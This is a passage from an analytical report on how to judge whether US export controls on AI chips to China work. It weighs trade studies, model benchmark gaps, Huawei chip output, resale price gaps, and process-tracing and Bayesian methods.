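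Miller's evidence is about the threat of punishment, so it does not prove that chip controls have hidden successes. He says in his reply that he doubts export controls work unless sanctions back them up. His evidence applies less well to a Chinese company that buys smuggled chips, which may face no penalty it fears, than to, say, a Malaysian data centre that could lose its supply of American chips.

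### The 2007 rule and the products that escaped it

Miller in effect made two comparisons at once: dependent countries with less dependent ones, and the years before a change with the years after. Economists call this difference-in-differences. They take the change in the group that a policy affected and subtract the change in a control group over the same period:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (control group after − before)

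For example, if the share of companies doing research rises by 10 percentage points in the affected group and by 6.4 points in the control group, the estimated effect is 3.6 points. The method assumes that, without the policy, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied an earlier American rule on exports to China. In July 2006 BIS published a draft that would restrict 77 categories of product if they were going to military users. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 categories and issued a final rule covering the other 59 in June 2007. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese companies that had imported products from any of the 59 categories before 2007 with companies that had imported only from the 18 dropped categories. Their sample covers about 10,400 companies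 from 2000 to 2013.

| Outcome | Share of companies before 2007 | Change against the control group | Reported change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported restricted goods from the US | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Imported restricted goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Spent money on research | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Applied for any patent | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |

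On these figures, the rule cut Chinese companies off from American goods, other countries did not fill the gap, and the companies responded with more research and became more inventive. The results give some support to both sides of the argument over chip controls.

The import figures are weaker evidence than they appear. By definition, no company in the control group had bought a restricted product before 2007, so its purchases of those products could only stay at zero or rise. Every company in the affected group had bought at least one, and a factory that bought a lathe in 2005 may not need another in 2008. The gap between the groups would therefore tend to narrow after 2007 even if the rule had no effect. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing imports of restricted products with imports of other products. Imports of the restricted products again fell relative to the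 others, but the statistical evidence was much weaker, partly because there were only 77 products.

The 49.1% rise in research spending has a different problem, which is that its size depends on the unit of money. Many companies spent nothing on research, so the calculation uses a function that behaves like a logarithm but still works at zero. Like adding one before taking logarithms, this makes the result change with the unit. Recording the same spending in units a thousand times smaller would turn 49% into roughly 90%. The share of companies doing research rose by 3.6 percentage points, a more modest result that does not depend on the unit.

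#### Was the control group a fair one?

BIS chose the 18 products by looking first at military usefulness, then at how much the United States exported, and then at whether other countries sold the same thing. The restricted list includes jet engines, optical fibre and computer-controlled lathes, while the dropped products include textile machinery and instruments for measuring voltage. If Beijing began spending more on militarily useful technology at about the same time, companies that used jet engines and optical fibre would have done more research than the others even without the American rule.

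Before 2007, research and patenting followed similar trends in both groups of companies. That makes a slow, long-standing difference between them unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a new Chinese subsidy introduced at the same time as the rule.

Liu and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing comparison companies. When they matched each affected company with a very similar one, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to control companies whose past resembles that of the affected ones. Most estimates stayed positive, but several lost statistical significance. This method requires complete records for the whole period, so they could use only about a third of the observations.

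Companies missing from the data are a larger worry. The sample includes only companies that imported one of the 77 products before 2007. It therefore leaves out a start-up that would have opened in 2009 with American lathes but never did, and a Chinese lathe maker founded in 2009 because American lathes had become hard to get. The first omission makes the rule look less effective and the second makes it look less counterproductive, and we cannot tell which matters more. The main survey also covers only manufacturers with sales above about $600,000 a year, so companies that shrank or closed could drop out. Lee's bounds could show how far those exits might change the patent results.

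In the study's most striking result, Chinese suppliers of the restricted products increased their patent applications in the restricted technologies by 361%, or about 0.07 applications per company per year from a base of about 0.02. The researchers had no record of who supplied whom before 2014, so they applied the 2014 network to the earlier years. The study would therefore treat a company that started making restricted goods because of the rule as an existing supplier, and count its new patents as an existing supplier's response. Some of the increase may come from how the sample was put together.

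Liu and colleagues found similar results when they counted only patents that the Chinese authorities later granted, which makes simple copying an unlikely explanation. They leave open whether the new research made companies more productive in the long run. That question is crucial for AI chips, because a company can file many patents and still be unable to manufacture a chip as good as Nvidia's.

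### Companies on the Entity List

The Entity List is a BIS blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence for almost anything made with American technology. BIS has added more than 1,300 Chinese companies since 2013, including Huawei and SMIC. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares the accounts of listed and unlisted companies from 2012 to 2024, and estimates that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and total assets by 36%. Listing did not significantly change the solvency ratio, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts, so it seems to make companies smaller without putting them out of business.

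Because BIS listed these companies in different years, a company listed in 2019 can be compared with similar companies that were not on the list at the time. The study uses a recent version of difference-in-differences that does not use already-listed companies as controls for newly listed ones. If the damage from listing grows over time, using them as controls would make a new listing look less harmful than it is.

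The 58% figure may still overstate what China lost. A listed company can move contracts to a new subsidiary that BIS has not yet listed, which, according to the paper, its data can't be used to track systematically. If a group earns 100 units of revenue before listing, and afterwards its main company earns 42 and a new affiliate earns 30, the main company's accounts show a 58% loss, but the group has lost only 28%. Other Chinese companies may also have picked up some of the lost business.

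Several earlier studies that Albertson and colleagues summarise found that listed companies increased their patents and their research intensity, which is research spending as a share of revenue or something similar. Research intensity can rise even when research spending falls. If a company's revenue falls from 100 to 42 and its research budget falls from 10 to 6, its research intensity rises from 10% to 14%, though it has cut research by 40%. An evaluator should ask for the amount spent as well as the share. The patent results don't have this problem, and they agree with what Liu and colleagues found for the 2007 rule.

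Another study in the same summary found that American suppliers stopped selling to Chinese customers in general after BIS blacklisted one of their customers. Some of the unlisted companies in the control group may therefore have suffered too, which would make the estimated damage from listing too small. Chinese customers then found new suppliers in China and elsewhere, which would reduce the damage over time.

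### What would work for AI chips

The most widely cited estimates for AI chips, such as those by the Institute for Progress and ChinaTalk, compare China's computing power with an assumed scenario, not with a control group. A better design has to work with only one main target country and a handful of companies that own or rent much of its compute.

Comparing countries, as Drezner, Nooruddin and Miller did, therefore won't work directly. Comparing companies restricted at different times doesn't help much either. BIS added companies to the Entity List one by one, but a chip rule applies to every Chinese company on the same day, so no Chinese companies remain uncovered for comparison. A Heckman correction would need a list of projects that might have started. A list fixed in advance from loans, leases and chip orders could meet that need for 2026, but the correction would also need a source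 of chance variation, such as which licensing officer handles an application, and far more projects than the list is likely to contain.

Miller's idea of dependence could be applied to companies instead of countries. If the export controls matter, companies that relied most on Nvidia before October 2022 should have cut their plans the most. But nearly all the large Chinese AI companies relied on Nvidia. The obvious exception, Huawei, would make a poor comparison group because it sells the chips that replace Nvidia's, so the export controls bring it customers.

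The November 2026 rule allows a comparison closer to the one with the 18 dropped products. It requires no licence for computing power that a Chinese customer uses only for a commercial recommender system. An evaluator could compare rented clusters for recommender systems with rented clusters for chatbots and other models, before and after the rule. The two groups would need to have grown at a similar pace before the rule, and the evaluator would have to classify clusters by what customers planned before the announcement. Otherwise a company could call its training cluster a recommender system and move it into the control group.

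The rule also singles out certain countries, so it is tempting to compare Malaysia, where every advanced chip now needs a licence, with the Philippines. But projects can move between them. Suppose each country has 100 units of planned computing power for Chinese customers, and 10 units move from Malaysia to the Philippines:

estimated effect = (90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20

The estimate shows a loss of 20 units, even though Chinese customers have lost only some time. Any comparison between parts of one connected market can produce this error, so the combined total should appear beside it.

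With few companies, the usual formulas for statistical uncertainty become unreliable. Albertson and colleagues use a permutation test for their smaller groups, and this method suits AI chips well. If a rule affects three of ten similar companies, the evaluator measures how much more those three cut their plans than the other seven did. The evaluator then repeats the calculation for all 120 possible groups of three and ranks the real gap among the results. If the real gap is the largest, a gap that big would arise by chance only once in 120 times, provided that any three companies were equally likely to be the affected ones. If the rule affects only one company in ten, even the most extreme result could arise by chance one time in ten, and no statistical technique can do much better with so few cases.

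Most of these studies also estimate the effect on an average company, which may be the wrong quantity. If ByteDance held 70% of the compute owned by ten companies and lost half of it, while the other nine each gained 10%, the average company would gain 4% but the total would fall by 32%. To estimate the change in the national total, an evaluator has to weight each company by the compute it had before the rule, and the result will depend mainly on what happened to ByteDance.

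## Reading AI models, chip production and prices as signs of success

Without a good control group, most public assessments of the chip controls rely on indirect signs. Chris Miller's July 2025 essay for AI Frontiers judges the controls separately against three aims. He concluded that they had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese companies from supplying AI data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. The only such data centre project he found abroad was a deal to put 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted.

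Each of these signs could have causes other than the controls. Huawei might sell little abroad because the controls leave it short of chips, or because foreign customers prefer Nvidia's software. To interpret each indicator below, we need to know what it would look like if the controls worked and what else could make it look that way.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

If the controls slow Chinese AI, the best Chinese models should trail the best American ones by more than they would have without the controls. Estimates of even the current gap vary with who measures it.

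LiveBench scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's interpretation of its results. Arena has people choose the better of two anonymous answers, and ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives its mid-October ranking. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, combines many benchmarks into one index, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* quotes that index.

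Others express the gap in months, by working out when an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did it for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company.

| Measure | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
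| LiveBench | September 2026 | 3% (83.4 against 81.1) |
| Arena, text | October 2026 | 37 points (1,525 against 1,488) |
| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 18 points (65 against 47) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |

Some of the smallest gaps come from scales that compress differences. On Arena, a 37-point lead means people prefer the American model about 55% of the time. On easy tests, every good model scores close to 100%. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro scores 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 100% on one set of mathematics problems, but they score 44% and 78% on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language.

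CAISI deals with this by treating models like students who sit an exam with questions of varying difficulty:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

It puts V4 Pro's ability at 800 and GPT-5.5's at 1,260. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance.

The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about two months behind American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are not public. CAISI's figure is probably more accurate, because private tests are harder to train for and CAISI fixed its list before seeing the results. However, The Decoder suggests that CAISI has its own political agenda, and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap while CAISI's show a widening one.

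The gap in months can also shrink while Chinese models stay almost as far behind in points. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed 145 in April, so those 9 points amounted to about seven months. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and are mostly Chinese, have trailed by an average of 8 points, which Epoch AI puts at four months. The gap in months shrank because American models are improving faster than before and gain a similar number of points in less time. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

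Recent changes in the gap are no easier to interpret. On LiveBench it fell from 15% early in 2026 to 3% in September, which Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst cited as a reason to doubt American technological supremacy. Weeks later the Artificial Analysis index showed an 18-point gap. Between the two readings, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, Artificial Analysis changed its method, American companies made their models harder to copy, and BIS restricted rented chips. The BIS rule had been in force for only days, too short a time to explain much of the gap.

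Differences in money and staff could also produce a gap between American and Chinese models. *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek has a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Lifting the controls would not immediately change funding or staffing, although Qian thinks the shortage of compute also discourages researchers from joining Chinese laboratories.

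### Why a strong Chinese model does not prove failure

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a cheap reasoning model. Technology shares plunged and a debate about the export controls began, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) describes.

Critics saw DeepSeek's R1 as proof that the controls had failed. If a Chinese company could come close to the leading American models for a few million dollars, restricting chips seemed pointless. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that Chinese companies are learning to make progress without constantly adding hardware.

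The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants stricter enforcement, drew the opposite lesson. It cites a later estimate of about $1.6 billion for the real cost, and argues that DeepSeek succeeded because it bought many chips just before the controls took effect. It expected such successes to become rarer.

The two costs probably measure different things. The $5.6 million looks like the cost of renting chips for a single training run, since DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out at about $2 an hour. The $1.6 billion makes more sense as the cost of a whole company's hardware. Anyone estimating what it takes to build a company like DeepSeek, rather than to repeat the run, needs the larger figure.

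Both sides leave out the comparison that matters, between R1 and the model DeepSeek would have trained with more chips. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of compute, a Chinese one has 10, and a new method makes each unit go twice as far. The laboratories now have the equivalent of 200 and 20. The Chinese laboratory can do things it could not do before, but it still has a tenth of the Americans' effective compute, because they can read about the method and use it too. Efficiency gains defeat the controls only if the aim was to keep China below some fixed level of ability, or if Chinese engineers can keep their methods secret.

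Compute and model quality are also only loosely related. Epoch AI's data include three models released within a month of each other in the summer of 2025:

| Model | Company | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | 5.0 × 10^26, a speculative estimate | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140 |

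Grok 4 used roughly 100 times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored two points more, which is within the margin of error. A policy could halve a company's compute and barely change the result of a comparison like this one.

Part of the explanation may be distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to it, though several of them deny this. A laboratory that learns from American models benefits from the compute that trained them. Its models will then follow the American frontier at some distance, however many chips it owns, so a narrow gap mainly reflects how easy American models are to copy. Likewise, a wider gap in 2027 might result from Anthropic's new defences against distillation and have little to do with chips.

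#### Which chips trained which model

A Chinese model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be better evidence that the controls had failed than one trained on Nvidia chips. Companies have claimed to have trained such models, but outsiders find the claims hard to check. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, about Huawei's systems.

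Meituan's claim is at least possible in terms of scale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one data centre in Inner Mongolia already holds Huawei chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. But a company that had used smuggled or rented Nvidia chips would have good reason to credit domestic ones, since that would please Beijing and avoid attention from Washington. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented.

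### Rationed services and idle data centres

A shortage of chips may limit China more in running models for users than in training them. After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict developers' access to it, which Miller attributes to the shortage. Wang Qi, a senior executive at Tencent Cloud, suggested in 2025 that the shortage could slow AI adoption or make it more expensive.

Other executives had complained for longer. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek again named compute as its biggest constraint in a December 2025 technical paper. A month later, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations of how soon they could catch up.

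Not every executive agrees. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports an August 2025 claim that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions. Huawei sells those chips, so the claim also serves as advertising. Complaints about shortages can be self-serving too, because a company can blame the restrictions for a late or disappointing model. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight. DeepSeek's paper comes fairly close to being one, since a company gains little by telling customers and rivals that it is short of compute.

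Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may be unused, which is a problem for this side of the argument. State-owned telecoms companies and others bought chips for data centres that they ran badly, and many of these sites are not stable enough to serve models at scale.

China can have idle chips and a chip shortage at the same time, because a chip in a poorly run site in western China doesn't help DeepSeek on the day its users multiply. But a country that uses a fifth of its chips could double its useful compute by using two-fifths, without importing anything. If the reports are right, China loses more compute to bad management than, by most estimates, it loses to the controls, and better management could offset much of the controls' effect.

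Prices for users also seem low for a country short of compute. The Business Times describes a brutal price war in China, and the DeepSeek and Tencent chatbots are free. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Companies may be selling at a loss to win customers, and Bloomberg Intelligence expects the industry could stay unprofitable until 2030. Low prices therefore don't prove that compute is plentiful, but rationing would be stronger evidence of scarcity if prices were also rising.

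### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in compute is far wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips will provide as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the upper end of Epoch AI's margin of error, Huawei reaches 6%.

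The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production, few of the chips use Chinese HBM.

| Chip | Number | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably not HBM |
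| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile of that memory will run out this year. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as China makes, it would reach only about 11%.

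This is closer to a traceable effect than anything in the comparison of models, because the shortage is in a part that the controls cover. The controls also explain some of the difference in speed. Without the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with TSMC's 224 million. Still, the ratio to Nvidia makes the controls look more effective than Huawei's own unit output does, which nearly doubled in a year. The ratio can fall even while Huawei grows, because Nvidia is growing quickly. For someone worried about chips for the Chinese military, the relevant figure is the 880,000 H100e rather than the 4%.

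Past forecasts of Huawei's output were too low. In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary said that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and Miller relied on that figure. The Council on Foreign Relations used 800,000 as a deliberately extreme assumption, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many. Much of that production used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the error came partly from underestimating leaks and stockpiles, not only Chinese factories. The figure for 2027 will be more informative, because by then Huawei should have used up most of the foreign parts.

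#### Do the controls speed up self-reliance?

Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they needed. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from over 95% to under 60%.

A country's chip self-sufficiency rate rises when it makes more chips or imports fewer. Suppose China buys 100 chips, 10 of them Chinese. If the controls then cut imports from 90 to 14 and Chinese production stays at 10, self-sufficiency rises from 10% to 42% even though China has lost about three-quarters of its supply. An evaluator should therefore use the number of chips China makes and ignore the percentage.

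That number has grown, but the controls may not be the reason, since Beijing's drive to replace foreign chips began before them. The Institute for Progress's figures imply that China would have gained about 4.3 million H100e in 2026 if it could have bought 26% of Nvidia's planned output. Even if all 880,000 H100e of Huawei's output exists only because of the controls, it would replace only about a fifth of that loss. This upper limit covers only one year, and it would be higher if Beijing had refused some of the Nvidia chips.

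### Why a price gap measures scarcity

If a chip costs $40,000 in Singapore and $70,000 in Shenzhen, traders have a reason to buy in Singapore and sell in Shenzhen. Where they can do so freely, the extra supply pushes the Shenzhen price down until the gap covers little more than shipping and tax. A lasting gap means something is restricting this trade. Its size shows the cost of getting one more chip past the barrier, including the middlemen's cut and compensation for the risk of prison.

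Resellers in China have reportedly charged about 1.5 to 2 times the price elsewhere for restricted Nvidia chips. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that compute as a whole costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. That is near the low end of the resellers' range, plausibly because the estimate also covers chips that companies buy legally. The estimate dates from 2025, before the H200 licences and the rule on rented compute.

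The price gap has an advantage over the other indicators because it compares the same chip inside and outside China at the same time, with the outside price as a rough control. A worldwide boom in demand raises both prices, so its effect on the gap largely cancels out.

Chip prices in China also depend on factors other than the American controls. A smuggled chip comes without a warranty, which should make it cheaper and hide some of the scarcity. Chinese demand may surge on its own, as it did after R1's release. Beijing's import limits also raise prices inside China, so the threefold rise in H200 server prices there reflects those limits as well as the American controls.

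Chinese chips limit how high the premium can go. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, assuming the 950DT sells for $20,000. If Huawei had plenty to sell, a buyer who needed only arithmetic would switch to the 950DT once a B300 cost more than 3.4 times its normal price. For work that depends on memory speed, the two chips perform equally per dollar, so a buyer would pay no premium. A falling premium could therefore mean that smuggling has become easier or that Huawei's chips have become good enough, and either would be a bad sign for the controls.

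#### From a price to a quantity

To estimate from prices how much compute the controls kept buyers from getting, an evaluator has to know how much buyers cut their purchases when prices rise, which economists call elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend a fixed amount, so if the price is 60% higher, they get 1 ÷ 1.6, or 62.5%, as much compute. As an illustration, the table applies three elasticities to ChinaTalk's estimate that China has 2.8 million H100e.

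| Elasticity | Compute lost | Averted (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (buyers pay up) | 21% | 0.7 million |
| 1 (fixed budget) | 38% | 1.7 million |
| 2 (buyers give up easily) | 61% | 4.4 million |

This method does not require a guess about China's share of the world's chips, so it is a useful check on estimates that do. But it needs an elasticity, which has to be guessed because nobody has published a measured one for Chinese AI companies. It also assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they want at the higher price. If they can't, the loss is larger.

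Lower spending explains more of the gap in AI compute between the United States and China than higher chip prices do. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. That alone would make a fourfold gap in compute, and the 60% premium in China widens it to about 6.4 times. Whether the gap is a sign that the controls work therefore depends largely on why Chinese companies spend less. The Council on Foreign Relations says they cannot get the chips. Brookings lists limited capital as a separate constraint, especially for start-ups. Lack of chips is the better explanation for large companies such as Alibaba, which planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, and lack of capital is the better one for small laboratories.

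### The case for each side

People who think the controls work can cite evidence with few gaps. Washington restricted HBM, Huawei ran short of it, and Huawei now uses slower memory in half of its chips. Chinese buyers pay well above the world price for Nvidia hardware, which they would not do if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful. DeepSeek, the company that critics of the controls cite most often, has named compute as its main limit. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that even if Chinese models match American ones, the United States keeps far more compute for deploying its models.

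This evidence is strong for judging whether China is short of chips today, but weaker for judging whether the shortage has set China back in ways the United States cares about, since Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier.

The best evidence for the view that the controls backfire is the trend. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits by 2030 to get round its lack of advanced lithography. Beijing has felt able to hold back H200s that its own companies want. There is also a precedent for controls backfiring, since the 2007 controls led Chinese suppliers to patent more. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and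 only partly because of leaky enforcement.

The critics lack evidence that Chinese chipmaking would have grown more slowly if Huawei had been able to buy the best tools and memory. Epoch AI also doubts that Huawei can close the gap this decade, because the bottleneck will move from memory to chip speed.

Much of the disagreement is about when the AI competition will be decided. The AI Futures Project thinks the answer is 2027 and 2028, in which case a temporary chip shortage in China matters a great deal. It accepts that China will be in a strong position if the decisive period comes in the 2030s. A critic who expects slower progress can therefore agree with every figure above and still conclude that the controls bring a few years of advantage but create a stronger rival.

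The table ranks the indicators by how different each would look if the controls worked and if they backfired, with the most useful first.

| Indicator | Latest reading | If the controls work | If they backfire | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Price gap between China and elsewhere | 1.5 to 2 times for resold chips | It lasts or widens | It closes as Chinese chips replace Nvidia's | Beijing's import limits |
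| 2. Huawei's output without foreign parts | Chinese HBM for about 240,000 chips in 2026 | About 1% of Nvidia's compute through 2028 | Well above that forecast | Subsidies that predate the controls |
| 3. Rationed services | DeepSeek restricted access in 2025 | Rationing continues even in well-run data centres | Rationing ends without more imports | Bad management, sudden popularity |
| 4. Executives' statements | DeepSeek names compute as its main limit | Complaints continue, even when costly to the speaker | Buyers, not only Huawei, say they have enough | Excuses and advertising |
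| 5. Gap between the best models | 3% to 8 months, depending on the measure | It widens | It narrows | Distillation, money, choice of tests |
| 6. China's self-sufficiency rate | 41% in 2025 | It rises because imports fall | It rises because output grows | Either cause alone is enough |

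## Combining the evidence into a verdict

Resale prices suggest that China is short of chips, yet its best AI models have stayed within months of the American ones. To reach a verdict, an evaluator must decide how much each piece of evidence should count. Political scientists face the same problem when they explain a single event, such as a war or a tax reform, and have no similar case to compare it with.

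### Testing one stopped project

Process tracing means searching a single case for evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is correct. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for a claim.

| Test | If the claim passes | If the claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more likely | It becomes slightly less likely |
| Hoop | It survives and becomes somewhat more likely | It is wrong |
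| Smoking gun | It is very probably right | It may still be right |
| Doubly decisive | It is right and its rivals are wrong | It is wrong |

In a murder case, a suspect who was in another city that night fails a hoop test and is ruled out. A suspect caught holding the smoking gun is very probably guilty, but a suspect without it may have thrown it away. Doubly decisive tests, which confirm one explanation and rule out the others, are rare in social science, though several weaker tests together can sometimes be as conclusive.

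Aolani's $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that ByteDance would use is a good test case. The claim is that the November 2026 rule stopped the project. The main rival explanations are that lenders had become nervous about AI in general or would have turned down this loan anyway.

| Evidence | Test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers the project | Hoop | Passes, since a Singapore company now needs a licence to bring advanced chips to Malaysia |
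| Lenders were still considering the loan when BIS announced the rule | Hoop | Passes, since Aolani had only recently begun inviting banks to join |
| Work on the loan stopped after the announcement | Hoop | Passes |
| Bankers blame the rule | Between a straw and a smoking gun | Passes, but the bankers are anonymous |
| A bank's files show that it had approved its share and withdrew because of the rule | Smoking gun | Nobody has published such files |
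| The data centre never opens, there or elsewhere | Hoop | Unknown until at least 2027 |

The bankers' statements support the claim, but less than a dated internal document would. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, advise treating testimony as the fact that a particular person said something, then asking how likely that person would be to say it under each explanation. A banker who feared breaking the rule would blame the rule, but so might one who had lost faith in Aolani, because blaming Washington is more polite.

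Rival explanations for the Aolani delay, such as general nervousness about AI, also need testing. According to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*, more than a dozen bankers said their teams were waiting to learn how the rule would affect borrowers. General nervousness would explain the delay well if the same banks stopped lending to everyone, but poorly if they kept lending to similar projects without Chinese customers.

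Loan contracts may soon provide better evidence. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want borrowers to prove they hold US licences before they can draw money to buy chips. If Aolani's lenders set this condition and cancel the loan after BIS refuses the licence, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the controls caused the cancellation. If BIS grants the licence and the banks still refuse to lend, the cause is probably something else, although the banks could still be afraid of future export rules.

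So far, the evidence that the rule stalled the loan is strong. It is still unclear whether the rule prevented the data centre, because Aolani could find other lenders or move the chips to another country.

Process tracing can explain how a cause produced an effect, but according to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, it cannot estimate the net effect of an intervention. Even ten well-documented cases like Aolani's would therefore not show how much less compute China has because of the controls.

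### Putting numbers on the evidence

The same reasoning works for the policy as a whole if the evaluator expresses it in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim mean a probability of 75%. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds by a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the rival is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 supports the rival, and a ratio of 1 supports neither.

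The numbers in the following example are illustrations, not estimates. The claim is that the controls have cut China's compute substantially, say by at least a quarter, and the rival claim is that they have made little difference. The evaluator initially favors neither claim, so the odds start at 1 to 1.

| Evidence | Chance if the controls cut compute substantially | Chance if they made little difference | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
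|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies drop many projects | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| A Chinese company releases a strong new model | 56% | 80% | 0.7 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Restricted chips resell at a high price | 80% | 40% | 2 | 4.2 to 1 |

Odds of 4.2 to 1 equal a probability of 4.2 ÷ 5.2, or 81%. The strong new model counts only slightly against the claim, because such models can appear even when chips are scarce.

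The 81% is too high if the evaluator counts the same shortage twice. Companies may drop projects because they can't get chips, and the same shortage raises the resale price. Someone who already knows about the dropped projects should then expect a high price whether or not the claim is true, so the ratio for the price is 1 instead of 2. The odds stay at 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each piece of evidence as if one already knew the evidence already counted.

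The right figure is probably between those two. The projects that stalled in November 2026 were mostly in Southeast Asia and depended on loans, while resale prices reflect the supply of chips inside China. Stalled projects and prices could move separately, so the price deserves some weight. A ratio of 1.3 would give odds of 2.7 to 1, or a probability of 73%.

#### How far to trust the answer

The choice of rival explanation affects the answer as much as the arithmetic does. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, a high chip price would be surprising if China had plenty of chips, but quite normal if Beijing's import limits had caused a shortage. Against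 that second explanation, the likelihood ratio for the price might be close to 1.

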